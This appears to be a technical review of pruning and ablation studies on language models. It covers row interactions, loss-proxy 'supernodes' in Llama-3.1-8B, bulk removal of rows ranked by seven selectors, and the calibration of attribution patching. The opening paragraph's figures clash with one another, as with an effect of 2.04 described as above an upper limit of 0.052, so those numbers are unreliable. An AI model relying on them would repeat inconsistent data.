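The measured effect for the DNABERT-2 pair is 2.04, above the upper limit of 0.052, and the effect for r161 and r749 is 2.1%, below the lower limit of 239%. The DNABERT-2 interaction also depends more steeply on the strength of the intervention than it would in a quadratic bowl. Halving both rows instead of deleting them reduced it from 2.01 to 0.053, a factor of 38 rather than four. Even an exact measurement of the intact model's curvature would therefore not have predicted the measured effect for either pair.

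### Predicting the effect of deleting several rows

Tzanakakis and colleagues asked whether interactions matter for prediction in general or only for one striking pair. They suppressed ten high-activation rows of DNABERT-2 in 118 different combinations and compared four ways of predicting the damage. Following the procedure Erramilli proposed, they fitted each model on 78 combinations, used 20 to choose how strongly to penalise large coefficients, and kept the last 20 for testing. They repeated the analysis with 100 different splits of the same combinations. The table gives the median $r^2$ on the held-out combinations, where a negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

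| Prediction | Rows halved | Rows deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the measured single effects | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| The same sum times one fitted factor | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| One fitted effect per row | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| One fitted effect per row and one per pair | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Predicting with the sum of the single effects was worse than not using it at all, and multiplying the sum by a constant recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A constant rescales each row's contribution, but it cannot add a contribution that appears only when two rows are missing. Fitting one effect per row did better because it used deletions of several rows at once. Each fitted value is roughly the row's average contribution when some of the others are also missing, whereas a single deletion measures its contribution when all the others are present.

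Adding the 45 pair terms improved the predictions again, reducing the mean absolute error in the original division of the data by 55% for halved rows and 24% for deleted rows. The pair model beat the additive one in all 100 divisions, although these reuse the same 118 measurements and are not independent trials. The coefficient for rows 264 and 294 was the largest of the 45 at both strengths, even though none of the 118 combinations consisted of just those two rows. The pair model still left about a quarter of the variance unexplained when rows were deleted, so there may be interactions among three or more rows.

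Other kinds of component interact too. Erramilli studied attention heads that help GPT-2 Small choose between two names, and measured how far the correct name's score exceeded the other name's. Deleting three primary heads reduced this margin by 0.463 and deleting eight backup heads reduced it by 0.350, but deleting all eleven reduced it by 1.869, so the backup heads matter much more once the primary ones are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also found a large interaction in the same circuit, but the effects of a random set of heads of the same size were roughly additive. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports a milder interaction between two whole feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small. Ablating them separately reduced a score by 0.374 and 0.517, and ablating both reduced it by 1.107.

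Effects can also overlap, so that the joint effect is smaller than the sum. *Accordion* (2026) tested a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing three adjacent repetitions together produced 15% to 33% of the sum of their individual effects, while removing three that were spaced apart produced 96% to 103%. In other cases, effects are nearly additive. In one experiment that changed Qwen-2.5-7B's activations along eight directions, Erramilli obtained a held-out $r^2$ of 0.983 with an additive model and found no detectable gain from pair terms.

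Assuming additivity seems safest for components that are unrelated or far apart. The top rows of an activation ranking often share a layer, a coordinate or a trigger, so the ranking may select exactly the rows whose effects are least likely to add up.

A calibration built on single deletions predicts the effect of deleting one row from an otherwise intact model. Even if the activation ratio exactly predicted the effect of deleting each row in SmolLM2's layer 7 on its own, adding the predictions for r161 and r749 would overstate the damage from deleting both by a factor of about 140. Enrichment also depends on which rows have already been deleted. At a threshold of 10%, r161 counts as important in the intact model but not after r749 is deleted, so precision and the base rate can change with each deletion.

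Measuring every pairwise interaction is feasible only for a short list of rows. The roughly 35 rows above the threshold in that layer form 595 pairs, while all 2,048 rows form about 2.1 million. Someone who has already decided which rows to delete can skip the pairwise measurements, delete the whole set, and measure the loss once.

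## Feed-forward channels ranked by estimated loss

Cherilyn and Safaai ranked the 458,752 feed-forward channels of Llama-3.1-8B by an estimate of how much each one affects the loss, and compared different ways of removing half of them at once.

### From masking a channel to an estimate of the loss

Their score, the loss proxy or LP, starts from what happens when one masks channel $i$ by setting its hidden unit $u_i$ to zero. The layer's output $y$ changes by $-u_iv_i$, where $v_i$ is the channel's column of the down-projection. With $g_y$ for the slope of the loss with respect to $y$ and $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives, the change in loss from masking the channel at one token is

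$$\Delta L\approx -u_i\,v_i^\top g_y+\tfrac12\,u_i^2\,v_i^\top H v_i .$$

The product $s_i=v_i^\top g_y$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $u_i$, so the first term is $-u_is_i$. This term nearly vanishes when averaged over many tokens, as it does for rows. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (Theis, Korshunova and colleagues, 2018) derived almost the same score for the feature maps of an image network. It also dropped this term, and found that including it made pruning worse.

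That leaves the curvature term. Since $H$ is expensive to compute, Cherilyn and Safaai first replace it with the Fisher information, which is roughly the curvature one would find if the next tokens came from the model's own predictions. They then estimate the Fisher information by multiplying the slope by itself:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\!\left[u_i^2\,v_i^\top g_y g_y^\top v_i\right]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\!\left[(u_i s_i)^2\right]=\mathrm{LP}_i .$$

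The average is over 64 passages of 512 tokens from WikiText-2.

Theis and colleagues explain that using squared slopes in place of curvature is exact when the model's predictions match the true distribution of the data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the necessary conditions are unlikely to hold in practice and that squared slopes do not generally capture curvature. Suppose a hidden unit has a value of 10 at every token, the loss has a curvature of 0.002 with respect to it, and the slope is 0.01 at half the tokens and −0.01 at the other half. The curvature term is then $\tfrac12\times0.002\times10^2=0.1$, but LP is $\tfrac12\times(10\times0.01)^2=0.005$, a twentieth of that.

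LP also leaves out interactions between tokens because it squares each token's contribution separately. Theis and colleagues instead sum the contributions from all positions in an image and then square the total.

Another derivation leads to nearly the same formula but gives it a different meaning. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) defines a filter's importance as the *squared* change in loss from removing it, and estimates this by squaring the first-order term. For a channel at one token, this gives $(u_is_i)^2$, which is LP without the factor of ½. If one channel has 100 times the LP of another, the derivation by Cherilyn and Safaai predicts 100 times the damage, while this one predicts 10 times. Both put the channels in the same order, so no test of the ranking can show which prediction is better. That would take a regression of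 measured effects on estimated ones, as researchers have done for gradient estimates of patching effects.

### How concentrated the proxy is

Cherilyn and Safaai use the term "supernodes" for the 1% of channels in each layer with the highest LP. Llama-3.1-8B has 143 supernodes in each of its 32 layers, or 4,576 in total. In the median layer, they hold 58.7% of the layer's total LP, and the share ranges from 33.0% to 86.1% across layers. The top channel in a layer typically has about 2,600 times the layer's mean LP, which is about 18% of the layer's total.

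These are shares of a proxy, not of measured damage. If damage grows with the square root of LP, as the 2019 derivation implies, the supernodes' share would be much smaller. For example, if all supernodes in a layer had the same LP and all its other channels had the same lower LP, a share of 58.7% would fall to about 11%. Measuring the supernodes' actual share of the damage would require deleting channels one at a time.

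LP ranks channels differently from weight norms. Within a layer, its median rank correlation is −0.003 with the norm of the channel's down-projection column, −0.005 with the norm of its up-projection row and 0.154 with the norm of its gate row. Its correlation with activation power, the mean squared activation of the hidden unit, is higher at 0.321. These correlations compare proxies with each other, so they don't show which proxy better matches the measured damage.

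Cherilyn and Safaai also compared the concentration of LP with that of its ingredients. With the aggregation method used for this comparison, the top 1% of channels by LP hold 40.2% of the total. The top-1% share is 27.0% for activation power and only 3.2% for the squared slope $s_i^2$. It is 38.3% for the product of each channel's average activation power and average squared slope. In the 8B model, LP is therefore hardly more concentrated than a score that ignores whether large activations and steep slopes occur at the same tokens. Whether they coincide matters much more in Llama-3.1-70B, where the share is 61.4% for LP and 32.1% for the product of averages.

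LP becomes more concentrated during training. In OLMo-2-7B, a model with public checkpoints, the median share of LP in the top 1% of channels rose from 18.6% at the first checkpoint, after about a billion tokens, to 71.7% in the final model. The first checkpoint's supernodes had a Jaccard overlap (the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.5% with the final ones, the same as two random sets of this size would have. The concentration therefore appears before the set of channels with the highest LP stabilizes.

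The choice of text also changes which channels are supernodes. Cherilyn and Safaai calculated LP on WikiText-2, web pages, code and scientific papers, and LP was highly concentrated on all four. But the average Jaccard overlap between the supernode sets from two of these sources was only about 6%, so they share about 16 of the 143 supernodes in a layer. Some of the disagreement may be noise from short samples. When the researchers used LP to prune the model, increasing the number of WikiText-2 passages from 64 to 128 lowered perplexity from 55.7 to 48.4.

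Cherilyn and Safaai recommend calculating LP on the kind of text the model will be used on. But in one of their own results, using 128 passages of web text instead of 128 from WikiText-2 lowered perplexity further, to 40.3, even though the test text was from WikiText-2.

### The case for testing only the top of the list

Cherilyn and Safaai checked LP against ablations by deleting single channels and measuring the change in loss. They found the effects so sparse and noisy that they prefer testing the top-ranked channels to computing a rank correlation over all channels.

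The formula for the pooled correlation in SmolLM2's layer 7 supports them. If only a share $p$ of the channels have effects larger than the noise, and the proxy ranks these first and in exactly the right order, it reduces to

$$\rho\approx1-(1-p)^3 .$$

If $p$ is 1%, even this perfect proxy has a coefficient of only 0.03.

The argument depends on effects being sparse, and they aren't sparse in every network. In the 2019 study, Molchanov and colleagues compared their squared gradient score with the measured effect of removing each filter from ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers. They estimated a Spearman coefficient above 0.93, much higher than for earlier scores. By the formula above, a coefficient of 0.93 is possible only if at least 59% of the filters have effects distinguishable from noise. Correlation over all components was an informative test for these networks because a poor score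 would have failed it.

Researchers can check which case applies by ablating the same random channels on two separate texts. If the two sets of measured effects barely correlate, no proxy is likely to correlate with either. Cherilyn and Safaai do not report this check. Some of the noise may also be avoidable. They ran the model in bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can hide small effects.

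Their validation figure shows larger ablation effects at higher percentiles of LP. They describe the difference in mean effects as substantial, and report that LP retrieves the most damaging channels more often than activation power does. This is more direct evidence of enrichment than any of the correlations between proxies, because it comes from deleting channels. But neither the caption nor the discussion of the figure gives a threshold for a damaging channel, a base rate or a precision, so readers cannot calculate an enrichment factor.

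A high mean can also come from a single channel. If deleting one supernode out of 143 raised the loss by 300% and deleting any of the others had no effect, the group's mean would be 2.1%, the same as if deleting each one raised the loss by 2.1%.

Ordering and calibration within the top 1% remain open questions. The argument about noise doesn't justify leaving them out, because the top channels should have effects large enough to measure. Deleting each of the 4,576 supernodes once would take about 76 minutes at one second per run. The results would give a rank correlation among the supernodes and show whether damage grows with LP, its square root or neither. Deleting a random sample of the remaining channels would provide the base rate and an estimate of how many damaging channels LP misses.

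### Half the channels removed at once

Cherilyn and Safaai mainly used pruning to test whether supernodes matter. They removed half of the channels without retraining, using several scores to decide which to keep. Magnitude scores a channel by the size of its weights, and activation L2 by the size of its activations. Seven other scores come from published pruning methods. One of them, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input, and OWL extends Wanda by removing a different share of each layer. Many of these methods normally remove individual weights, so the researchers summed the weight scores within each channel.

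The table includes the share of supernodes that each method removed, called the hit rate in the paper. A random mask should remove half of them. The enrichment factor is calculated for supernodes in the kept half, so its maximum is 2. The last column converts perplexity into the relative rise in loss from the intact model, which has a perplexity of 6.2.

| Method | Supernodes removed | Enrichment of the kept half | Perplexity | Relative rise in loss |
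|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIA | 15.5% | 1.69 | 109.7 | 157% |
| Activation L2 | 19.6% | 1.61 | 65.5 | 129% |
| SlimLLM | 22.0% | 1.56 | 178.2 | 184% |
| OWL | 22.0% | 1.56 | 585.4 | 249% |
| Wanda | 24.3% | 1.51 | 989.2 | 278% |
| LLM-Pruner | 26.8% | 1.46 | 607.3 | 251% |
| SparseGPT | 34.6% | 1.31 | 5,256 | 370% |
| Magnitude | 41.7% | 1.17 | 9,790 | 404% |
| Random mask | about 50% (expected) | about 1 | 17,429 | 435% |
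| FLAP | 59.4% | 0.81 | 220,167 | 574% |

Magnitude pruning removed 1,910 supernodes, a hit rate of 41.7%, while a random mask would remove about 2,288. Magnitude is slightly better than chance at keeping supernodes, with an enrichment factor of only 1.17, and FLAP is worse than chance. Random variation would change the count by only about 34, so both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

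Hit rate and perplexity rank the methods in nearly the same order, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.97 excluding the random mask, whose hit rate is only an expectation. But the hit rate does not predict how much damage a method does. OWL removed 1,009 supernodes and SlimLLM removed 1,005, yet their perplexities are 585 and 178. Activation L2 removed 187 more supernodes than RIA but ended with a much lower perplexity.

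One reason is that the hit rate counts every supernode equally, even though the top channel in a typical layer has about 44 times the LP of the average supernode. OWL and SlimLLM may have removed different supernodes, and adding up the LP of the removed channels would show whether this explains the gap. Supernodes also make up less than half a percent of the 229,376 channels that each method removed, and the choice of the other channels affects the loss too.

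### Removing supernodes on purpose

A comparison of pruning methods cannot separate the effect of removing supernodes from the effects of these other choices. Cherilyn and Safaai therefore generated random masks of a fixed size and controlled how many supernodes each mask removed. Removing 30% of the supernodes instead of none increased perplexity from about 300 to about 1,000, which adds about 1.2 nats to the loss. If these masks removed half of all channels, as in the main comparison, only 0.6% of the removed channels were different. As a group, the supernodes matter far more than ordinary channels.

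With half of the channels removed in this experiment, the loss is 9.8 nats for an ordinary random mask, about 5.7 for a random mask that keeps every supernode, and 4.0 for a mask chosen entirely by LP. Keeping the supernodes thus accounts for about 70% of LP's improvement over the ordinary random mask, and choosing better among the remaining channels accounts for the other 30%.

The damage grows faster than the number of supernodes removed. Going from a hit rate of 30% to the roughly 50% of an ordinary random mask adds 2.9 nats, more than twice as much as the first 30 points. Interactions between channels could produce this pattern, and so could a few supernodes whose removal is catastrophic, since a mask is more likely to include them at higher hit rates.

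Deleting half the channels, starting with all the supernodes, raised perplexity to 811,894, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. This result does not isolate the effect of the supernodes, because they make up only 1% of the channels and about 98% of the deleted channels were not supernodes. Cherilyn and Safaai also tried replacing the supernodes' activations with their averages instead of deleting them. This was catastrophic too, while doing the same to random channels had a negligible effect. The model must therefore depend on how the supernodes' activations vary from token to token, and not just on their average output.

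### When protection makes no difference

The same researchers built SCAR, a pruning method that protects supernodes. Its simplest version, SCAR-LP, keeps the supernodes and removes other channels in order of LP, lowest first. It reached a perplexity of 55.8. The pruned model is still badly damaged, with more than double its original loss, but every method in the table above did worse. A more elaborate version, which more readily removes channels that write to the same output coordinates as the supernodes and largely duplicate their contributions, reached 54.8.

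When the researchers exempted random channels instead of the supernodes, perplexity was 55.9, with a spread of 0.5. Protecting the supernodes therefore gave no measurable benefit. The researchers explain that many supernodes have LP scores far above the cutoff for removal, so the method would have kept them anyway.

The published algorithm implies that this is true of every supernode. SCAR removes at most 70% of the channels in any layer, starting with the lowest LP, so it never reaches the top 1%. Exempting the supernodes therefore cannot change the result at any sparsity the algorithm allows. The perplexity of 55.8 is evidence that LP is a good pruning score, but it provides no evidence about the exemption's value.

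The same problem affects a comparison on Llama-3.1-70B, in which Cherilyn and Safaai exempted from pruning either the top 1% of channels by LP or the top 1% by activation size. The two sets shared only 15.4% of their channels, yet perplexity at 50% sparsity was 10.71 with both. They conclude that channels with large activations can serve as a substitute protected set. But pruning by LP keeps the LP-defined supernodes in both cases, so they never tested the activation-defined set as the only protection.

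A real test would combine the exemption with a score that otherwise removes many supernodes, such as magnitude. If exempting the LP-defined set lowered magnitude's perplexity of 9,790 much more than exempting an equally large set of activation outliers, that would show that LP identifies the channels that most need protection. Removing channels from both ends of each ranking would be a further check.

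The activation L2 results suggest that LP may overstate the importance of some supernodes. Pruning by activation L2 removed 897 supernodes, but the loss was only 0.16 nats higher than with SCAR-LP, which removed none. In the random-mask experiment, a similar hit rate would have added about 0.8 nats if the damage had grown evenly with the hit rate. Perhaps supernodes with small activations, whose high LP comes mainly from steep slopes, matter less than the others. The other channels removed by activation L2 may also have been less important than those removed by SCAR-LP. Only deleting the 897 supernodes separately would distinguish the two explanations.

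Differences between models also limit what one can infer from the concentration of LP. With half of the channels removed, perplexity on Mistral-7B was 352 with Wanda and 25.3 with a version of SCAR. On OLMo-2-7B, where LP is more concentrated than in Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda and SCAR-LP nearly tied, at 15.20 and 15.43. If Wanda keeps nearly all of OLMo's supernodes, one would expect a near tie even if they are essential. If it removes many of them, LP must overstate how much this model depends on them. Cherilyn and Safaai give hit rates only for Llama-3.1-8B, so their results don't show which is the case.

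## Removing rows in bulk to compare seven selectors

Cherilyn and Safaai removed channels only from the bottom of each ranking in their main comparison. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) removed rows from both ends of seven rankings in each of five language models.

### Lowest-first and highest-first removal

A "selector" is any rule that gives each row an importance score. Each selector ranks all the rows in a model's attention and feed-forward projections together. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows. About 10% are in down-projections, like the rows in the 22-model census, and two thirds are in gate and up projections. Setting row $i$ of the gate or up projection to zero makes the hidden unit $u_i$ zero for every input, which is equivalent to deleting channel $i$.

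For a selector $S$ and a removal rate $k$, Eswar and colleagues set the lowest-ranked $k$% of rows to zero and measured perplexity on 256 passages from WikiText-2. Then they started again from the intact model and did the same with the highest-ranked $k$%. A good selector should give a low perplexity in the lowest-first run and a high one in the highest-first run. They call the difference the validity gap:

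$$\text{Gap}(S,k)=\text{PPL}_{\text{highest first}}(S,k)-\text{PPL}_{\text{lowest first}}(S,k).$$

They used rates from 5% to 90% without retraining, and 30% for the main comparison.

| Selector | Score of a row |
|---|---|
| Random | A random number (results averaged over three draws) |
| Magnitude | Mean absolute weight in the row |
| Wanda | Sum of the row's absolute weights, each multiplied by the typical size of its input |
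| Mean activation | Mean absolute output of the row |
| LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) | The row's share of the loss when one passes the loss backwards and divides it up at each layer |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient accumulated over 16 steps from a baseline of zero to the actual input |
| Consensus | Average of the row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients |

The last three are attribution methods, which trace the loss back to individual components. Magnitude is the only structural proxy.

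The Wanda entry differs from the published method. The original scores individual weights and removes the lowest-scored ones within each row, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains, so it never compares rows. Eswar and colleagues summed the scores in each row and compared the sums across the whole model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a down-projection row has 14,336 weights and any other row has 4,096, so row length alone could raise or lower a sum. Their results are therefore weak evidence about Wanda as people normally use it.

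### Results at 30%

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. The last column is the difference between the two perplexities after converting each to loss.

| Selector | Lowest-first perplexity | Highest-first perplexity | Validity gap | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 9.6 |
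| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 9.2 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 1.9 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 1.0 |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | −0.2 |
| Magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,135 | 0.7 |

The attribution methods are far better at finding rows that the model can do without, but removing those rows still lowers accuracy substantially. Average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 67.1% to 39.2% with the consensus and to 38.3% with integrated gradients. With LRP it fell to 29.2%, slightly below the 31.6% for random removal, even though LRP's perplexity was about 900 times lower.

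The same division appears in the other four models. At 30%, lowest-first perplexity was below 1,000 for every attribution method and above 48,000 for every other selector.

| Model | Intact | Consensus | Integrated gradients | LRP | Best of the other four | Largest validity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 149 | 603 | 288 | 93,828 | LRP |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 120 | 993 | 599 | 48,289 | Integrated gradients |
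| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 66 | 98 | 830 | 139,874 | LRP |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 187 | 229 | 724 | 65,900 | Magnitude |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 141 | 135 | 514 | 316,743 | Integrated gradients |

This ordering does not hold at every removal rate. On Gemma-3-12B, removing the lowest 10% of rows by Wanda or by mean activation left perplexity at 19.0, while the attribution methods raised it to between 36 and 57. At 15% the order reversed again, with perplexity at 15,100 for Wanda and 60 for the consensus. Gemma-3-12B also processes images, and rows that only handle images would have no activation on text, so removing them would not raise perplexity. Eswar and colleagues count 499 layers in this model, well over seven per block, so their ranking may include such rows. It isn't clear why the attribution methods would not also have ranked these rows low.

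The researchers also tested a check that needs less compute: whether a selector ranks the rows the same way when given more text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 calibration passages was 0.9998 for Wanda and 0.994 for mean activation, but only 0.913 for LRP. A reproducible ranking can therefore still be a poor one. Magnitude would pass this check perfectly because it uses no text.

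### Enrichment at each end of the list

Bulk removal tests enrichment in two ways. The lowest-first run tests whether the bottom of the list contains fewer important rows than a random set of the same size, and the highest-first run tests whether the top contains more. At 30% removal, the lowest-first test is much harder to pass. If a model has a few rows like the catastrophic ones in the census, a selector must keep all of them out of its bottom 413,000 rows to pass the lowest-first test, but needs only one of them in its top 413,000 to pass the highest-first test.

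LRP shows that a selector can be good at identifying important rows without being good at identifying unimportant ones. It has the largest gap on Llama-3.1-8B, but its lowest-first perplexity is almost 13 times that of the consensus. This barely affects the gap, because subtracting 830 from 8.32 million changes it by only 0.01%. Even if its lowest-first perplexity were 83,000, LRP would still have the largest gap in the table.

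LRP's advantage over ordinary random removal seems to come from how many rows it takes from each layer, not from which rows it takes. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows but took as many from each layer as LRP had. Perplexity was 459, lower than when they removed the rows LRP had ranked lowest. The same happened on Qwen3-8B, where perplexity was 649 for the control and 724 for LRP. For integrated gradients, the choice of rows clearly matters, since perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B was 97.8 with the method's own rows and 1,301 with the corresponding control.

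Adding noise to LRP's ranks, by averaging them with shuffled ranks from integrated gradients, lowered perplexity from 830 to 119. Most likely, LRP's lowest 30% includes a few rows that are very damaging to remove, and the noise moved some of them out of the set.

Magnitude shows the opposite pattern, which is easiest to see at 5%, where random removal does less damage. The random selector has no real top or bottom, so its two runs give two random averages for comparison. Removing the 5% of rows with the largest mean weights did more damage than either average in all five models, so the top of the magnitude ranking is enriched. But removing the 5% with the smallest mean weights also did more damage than either average in four of the five. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 1.09 million without the largest rows, 17,200 without the smallest, and 35 and 91 in the random runs.

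Small rows may not be important in themselves. Typical weight sizes can differ between layers and between projections, so the lowest 5% of a pooled ranking might include most of the rows in one projection. The control with matched layers would test this, but Eswar and colleagues ran it only for LRP and integrated gradients. Until someone runs it for magnitude, these results are evidence against comparing mean weights across a whole model, but provide little evidence about comparing them within a layer.

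Researchers who evaluate explanations of image classifiers have found the same disagreement between the two ends of the ranking. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that the disagreement is inherent because features share information. If the rest of an image repeats what the highest-scored pixels show, removing those pixels has little effect on the classifier's output. Redundant rows in a language model could produce the same result.

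### Why the gap is not an effect size

Guessing uniformly over Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives a perplexity of about 128,000, or a loss of 11.8 nats. In the table, all seven highest-first values and four of the lowest-first values for this model are above that level. A model can do worse than uniform guessing by confidently predicting wrong tokens, and there is no limit to how much worse. Above 128,000, perplexity mostly measures how confident a broken model is in its wrong predictions.

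These perplexities change erratically with the removal rate. Removing LRP's highest-ranked rows from Llama-3.1-8B gave a perplexity of 2.14 million at 25% removal, 8.32 million at 30% and 1.40 million at 35%. Random removal at 35% gave 1.50 million. LRP's large gap at 30% therefore depends on the choice of rate. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity under the same procedure fell from 1.29 billion at 5% removal to about 152,000 from 55% onwards, which is what uniform guessing over that model's vocabulary would give.

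Some perplexities in the two smallest models reach the limit of the number format, and Eswar and colleagues advise reading those only as a sign that the model has collapsed. But they still treat LRP's highest-first perplexity of $1.04\times10^{11}$ on Llama-3.2-1B as a meaningful quantity, although that model had collapsed too.

Saturation also makes the gap unreliable for ranking selectors. On Qwen3-8B, magnitude has the largest gap, 1.65 billion, although its lowest-first perplexity of 7.38 million is no better than random's 7.19 million. On Gemma-3-12B, the random selector has an expected gap of zero but by chance has a measured gap of −3.01 billion, more than 1,000 times the size of LRP's gap of 2.40 million.

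Subtracting losses instead of perplexities gives a better comparison, and on Llama-3.1-8B it puts the consensus first and LRP third. Losses can also be capped at 11.8 nats, because a model at that level has no predictive value left. The difference is then 7.6 nats for the consensus, 7.2 for integrated gradients, 5.0 for LRP and zero for the other four. But every highest-first run reaches the cap, so these differences depend only on the lowest-first losses. At 30% removal, the experiment therefore can't show which selector is best at finding important rows.

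Even without saturation, removing rows in bulk would not measure the effect size of a single row. Removing the lowest 30% of rows by consensus from Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss by 1.83 nats, an average of about 0.0000044 nats for each of the 413,000 rows. Like the mean effect of the supernodes, this average could come entirely from one row. The effects of single rows also need not add up to the total. Deleting a channel's gate row has the same effect as deleting its up-projection row, and deleting both does no more damage than deleting either, so adding the two effects would count the same damage twice.

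The effects of deletions can also cancel, as they did for two rows of SmolLM2. On Llama-3.2-3B, removing the consensus's lowest 10% of rows raised perplexity from 13.3 to 257, but removing its lowest 25%, which includes all the same rows, raised it to only 74.9. Removing the additional 15% therefore offset much of the damage from removing the first 10%.

### Does subtraction remove the shock of ablation?

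Zeroing hundreds of thousands of rows puts a network into states that did not occur in training, so some of the damage may reflect this general shock rather than the importance of the deleted rows. Eswar and colleagues argue that the gap corrects for this because both runs zero the same number of rows in the same model, so the shock should be the same in both and cancel in the subtraction. They add that random removal produces a gap near or below zero, which suggests that ablation alone does not create a positive gap.

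The cancellation fails on the perplexity scale. Suppose that without any shock the two runs would give losses of 6 and 4 nats, and that the shock adds 3 nats to each. The gap is then

$$e^{9}-e^{7}\approx 7{,}006\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad e^{6}-e^{4}\approx 349 .$$

The shock multiplies the gap by 20. The difference in loss is 2 nats with or without the shock, so subtracting losses would remove the effect of a shock of this kind.

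The disturbance from zeroing rows would still have to be equally large in both runs, and zeroing equal numbers of rows doesn't guarantee that. The attribution methods assign more importance to early and middle layers, so highest-first removal takes more rows from those layers and lowest-first removal takes more from late ones. A disturbance in an early layer passes through more of the network and may grow on the way. Some of the gap between the runs could therefore come from the depth of the zeroed rows.

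The argument from random removal correctly implies that ablation alone should not favour a positive gap, since neither of two random sets is expected to do more damage than the other. But a gap can still be far from zero by chance. On Llama-3.2-1B, six random removals of 30% gave perplexities from 231,000 to 707,000.

Subtraction is better supported in image classification, where the method originated. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found that explanation methods ranked differently depending on whether the most or least influential parts of an image were removed first. Taking the difference between the two gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding pixels. They measured the classifier's probability for its original answer, which lies between 0 and 1, and averaged it over all removal levels,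 so no single removal rate or end of the ranking could dominate the result. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses the same kind of difference and repeats the test with blurred pixels instead of a uniform colour, because the result depends on the replacement. Accuracy on the eight language tasks also lies between 0 and 1, but Eswar and colleagues report it only for lowest-first removal.

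## Attribution patching: regressing measured effects on estimated ones

Eswar and colleagues scored their selectors by the damage from removing thousands of rows together, so they never compared a row's score with the effect of removing that row alone. Researchers studying attribution patching have made this comparison for other components by regressing measured effects on estimated ones.

### Swapping in an activation from another prompt

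Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. A common clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, a third name replaces the second "John", so the text no longer favours either answer. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. They then run the clean prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, and let the later layers recompute. The effect size is the change in a chosen metric $M$, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If the clean activation is $a$ and the corrupted one is $a+\delta$, the effect is

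$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a).$$

Setting a component to zero is the special case $\delta=-a$.

Attribution patching replaces this measurement with a gradient estimate, the slope of the metric times the displacement $\delta$:

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta .$$

The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly. Suppose that moving an activation a fraction $t$ of the way to its corrupted value raises the metric by $1-e^{-2t}$. The slope at the start is 2, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 2. But the curve flattens, and the measured rise at $t=1$ is only 0.86, less than half the estimate. A curve that starts flat and then steepens would make the estimate too small. In the extreme case, the starting point is a minimum of the metric, as it is when the metric is the divergence between the patched model's predictions and the intact model's. The slope is then zero for every component,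 so attribution patching predicts no effect for any of them.

### What a slope of 0.531 means

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy compared estimated and measured effects for the edges of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531 and an $R^2$ of 0.27. Their discussion of the plot implies that estimates are on the horizontal axis, so the line predicts measured effects from estimated ones.

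The researchers conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope of 0.531 from regressing measured effects on estimated ones doesn't establish this alone. In ordinary least squares, that slope times the slope from regressing estimated effects on measured ones equals $R^2$, so the second slope is $0.27/0.531\approx0.51$. By the same reasoning, the second slope would imply that measured effects are about twice as large as the estimates. Both slopes are near a half because the points scatter widely and the two sets of values have almost the same spread.

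The line is still the right conversion for predicting an edge's effect from its estimate, but it leaves 73% of the variance unexplained. Its typical error is only about 15% smaller than the error from predicting the average effect for every edge. The raw estimates do even worse without the conversion, explaining only about 6% of the variance if the two sets of values have the same average.

Some of the largest errors come from a few edges. Syed and colleagues traced the metric along the path from the clean to the corrupted activation for three outliers and found a flattening curve each time, as in the example above. All three edges start at the model's token and position embeddings. They suggest that the curve flattens because a mixture of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model. Such outliers can strongly influence a fitted line, so the slope for the other edges may be quite different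 from 0.531.

### Selecting edges with badly calibrated scores

The same estimates were good at finding circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest absolute estimates and checked them against circuits that other researchers had found by hand for three tasks. They compared the results with ACDC, an automated method that patches edges and removes those with little effect. Attribution patching had the largest area under the ROC curve on two tasks, and a version of ACDC had the largest on the third. On the task with Mary and John, only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25.

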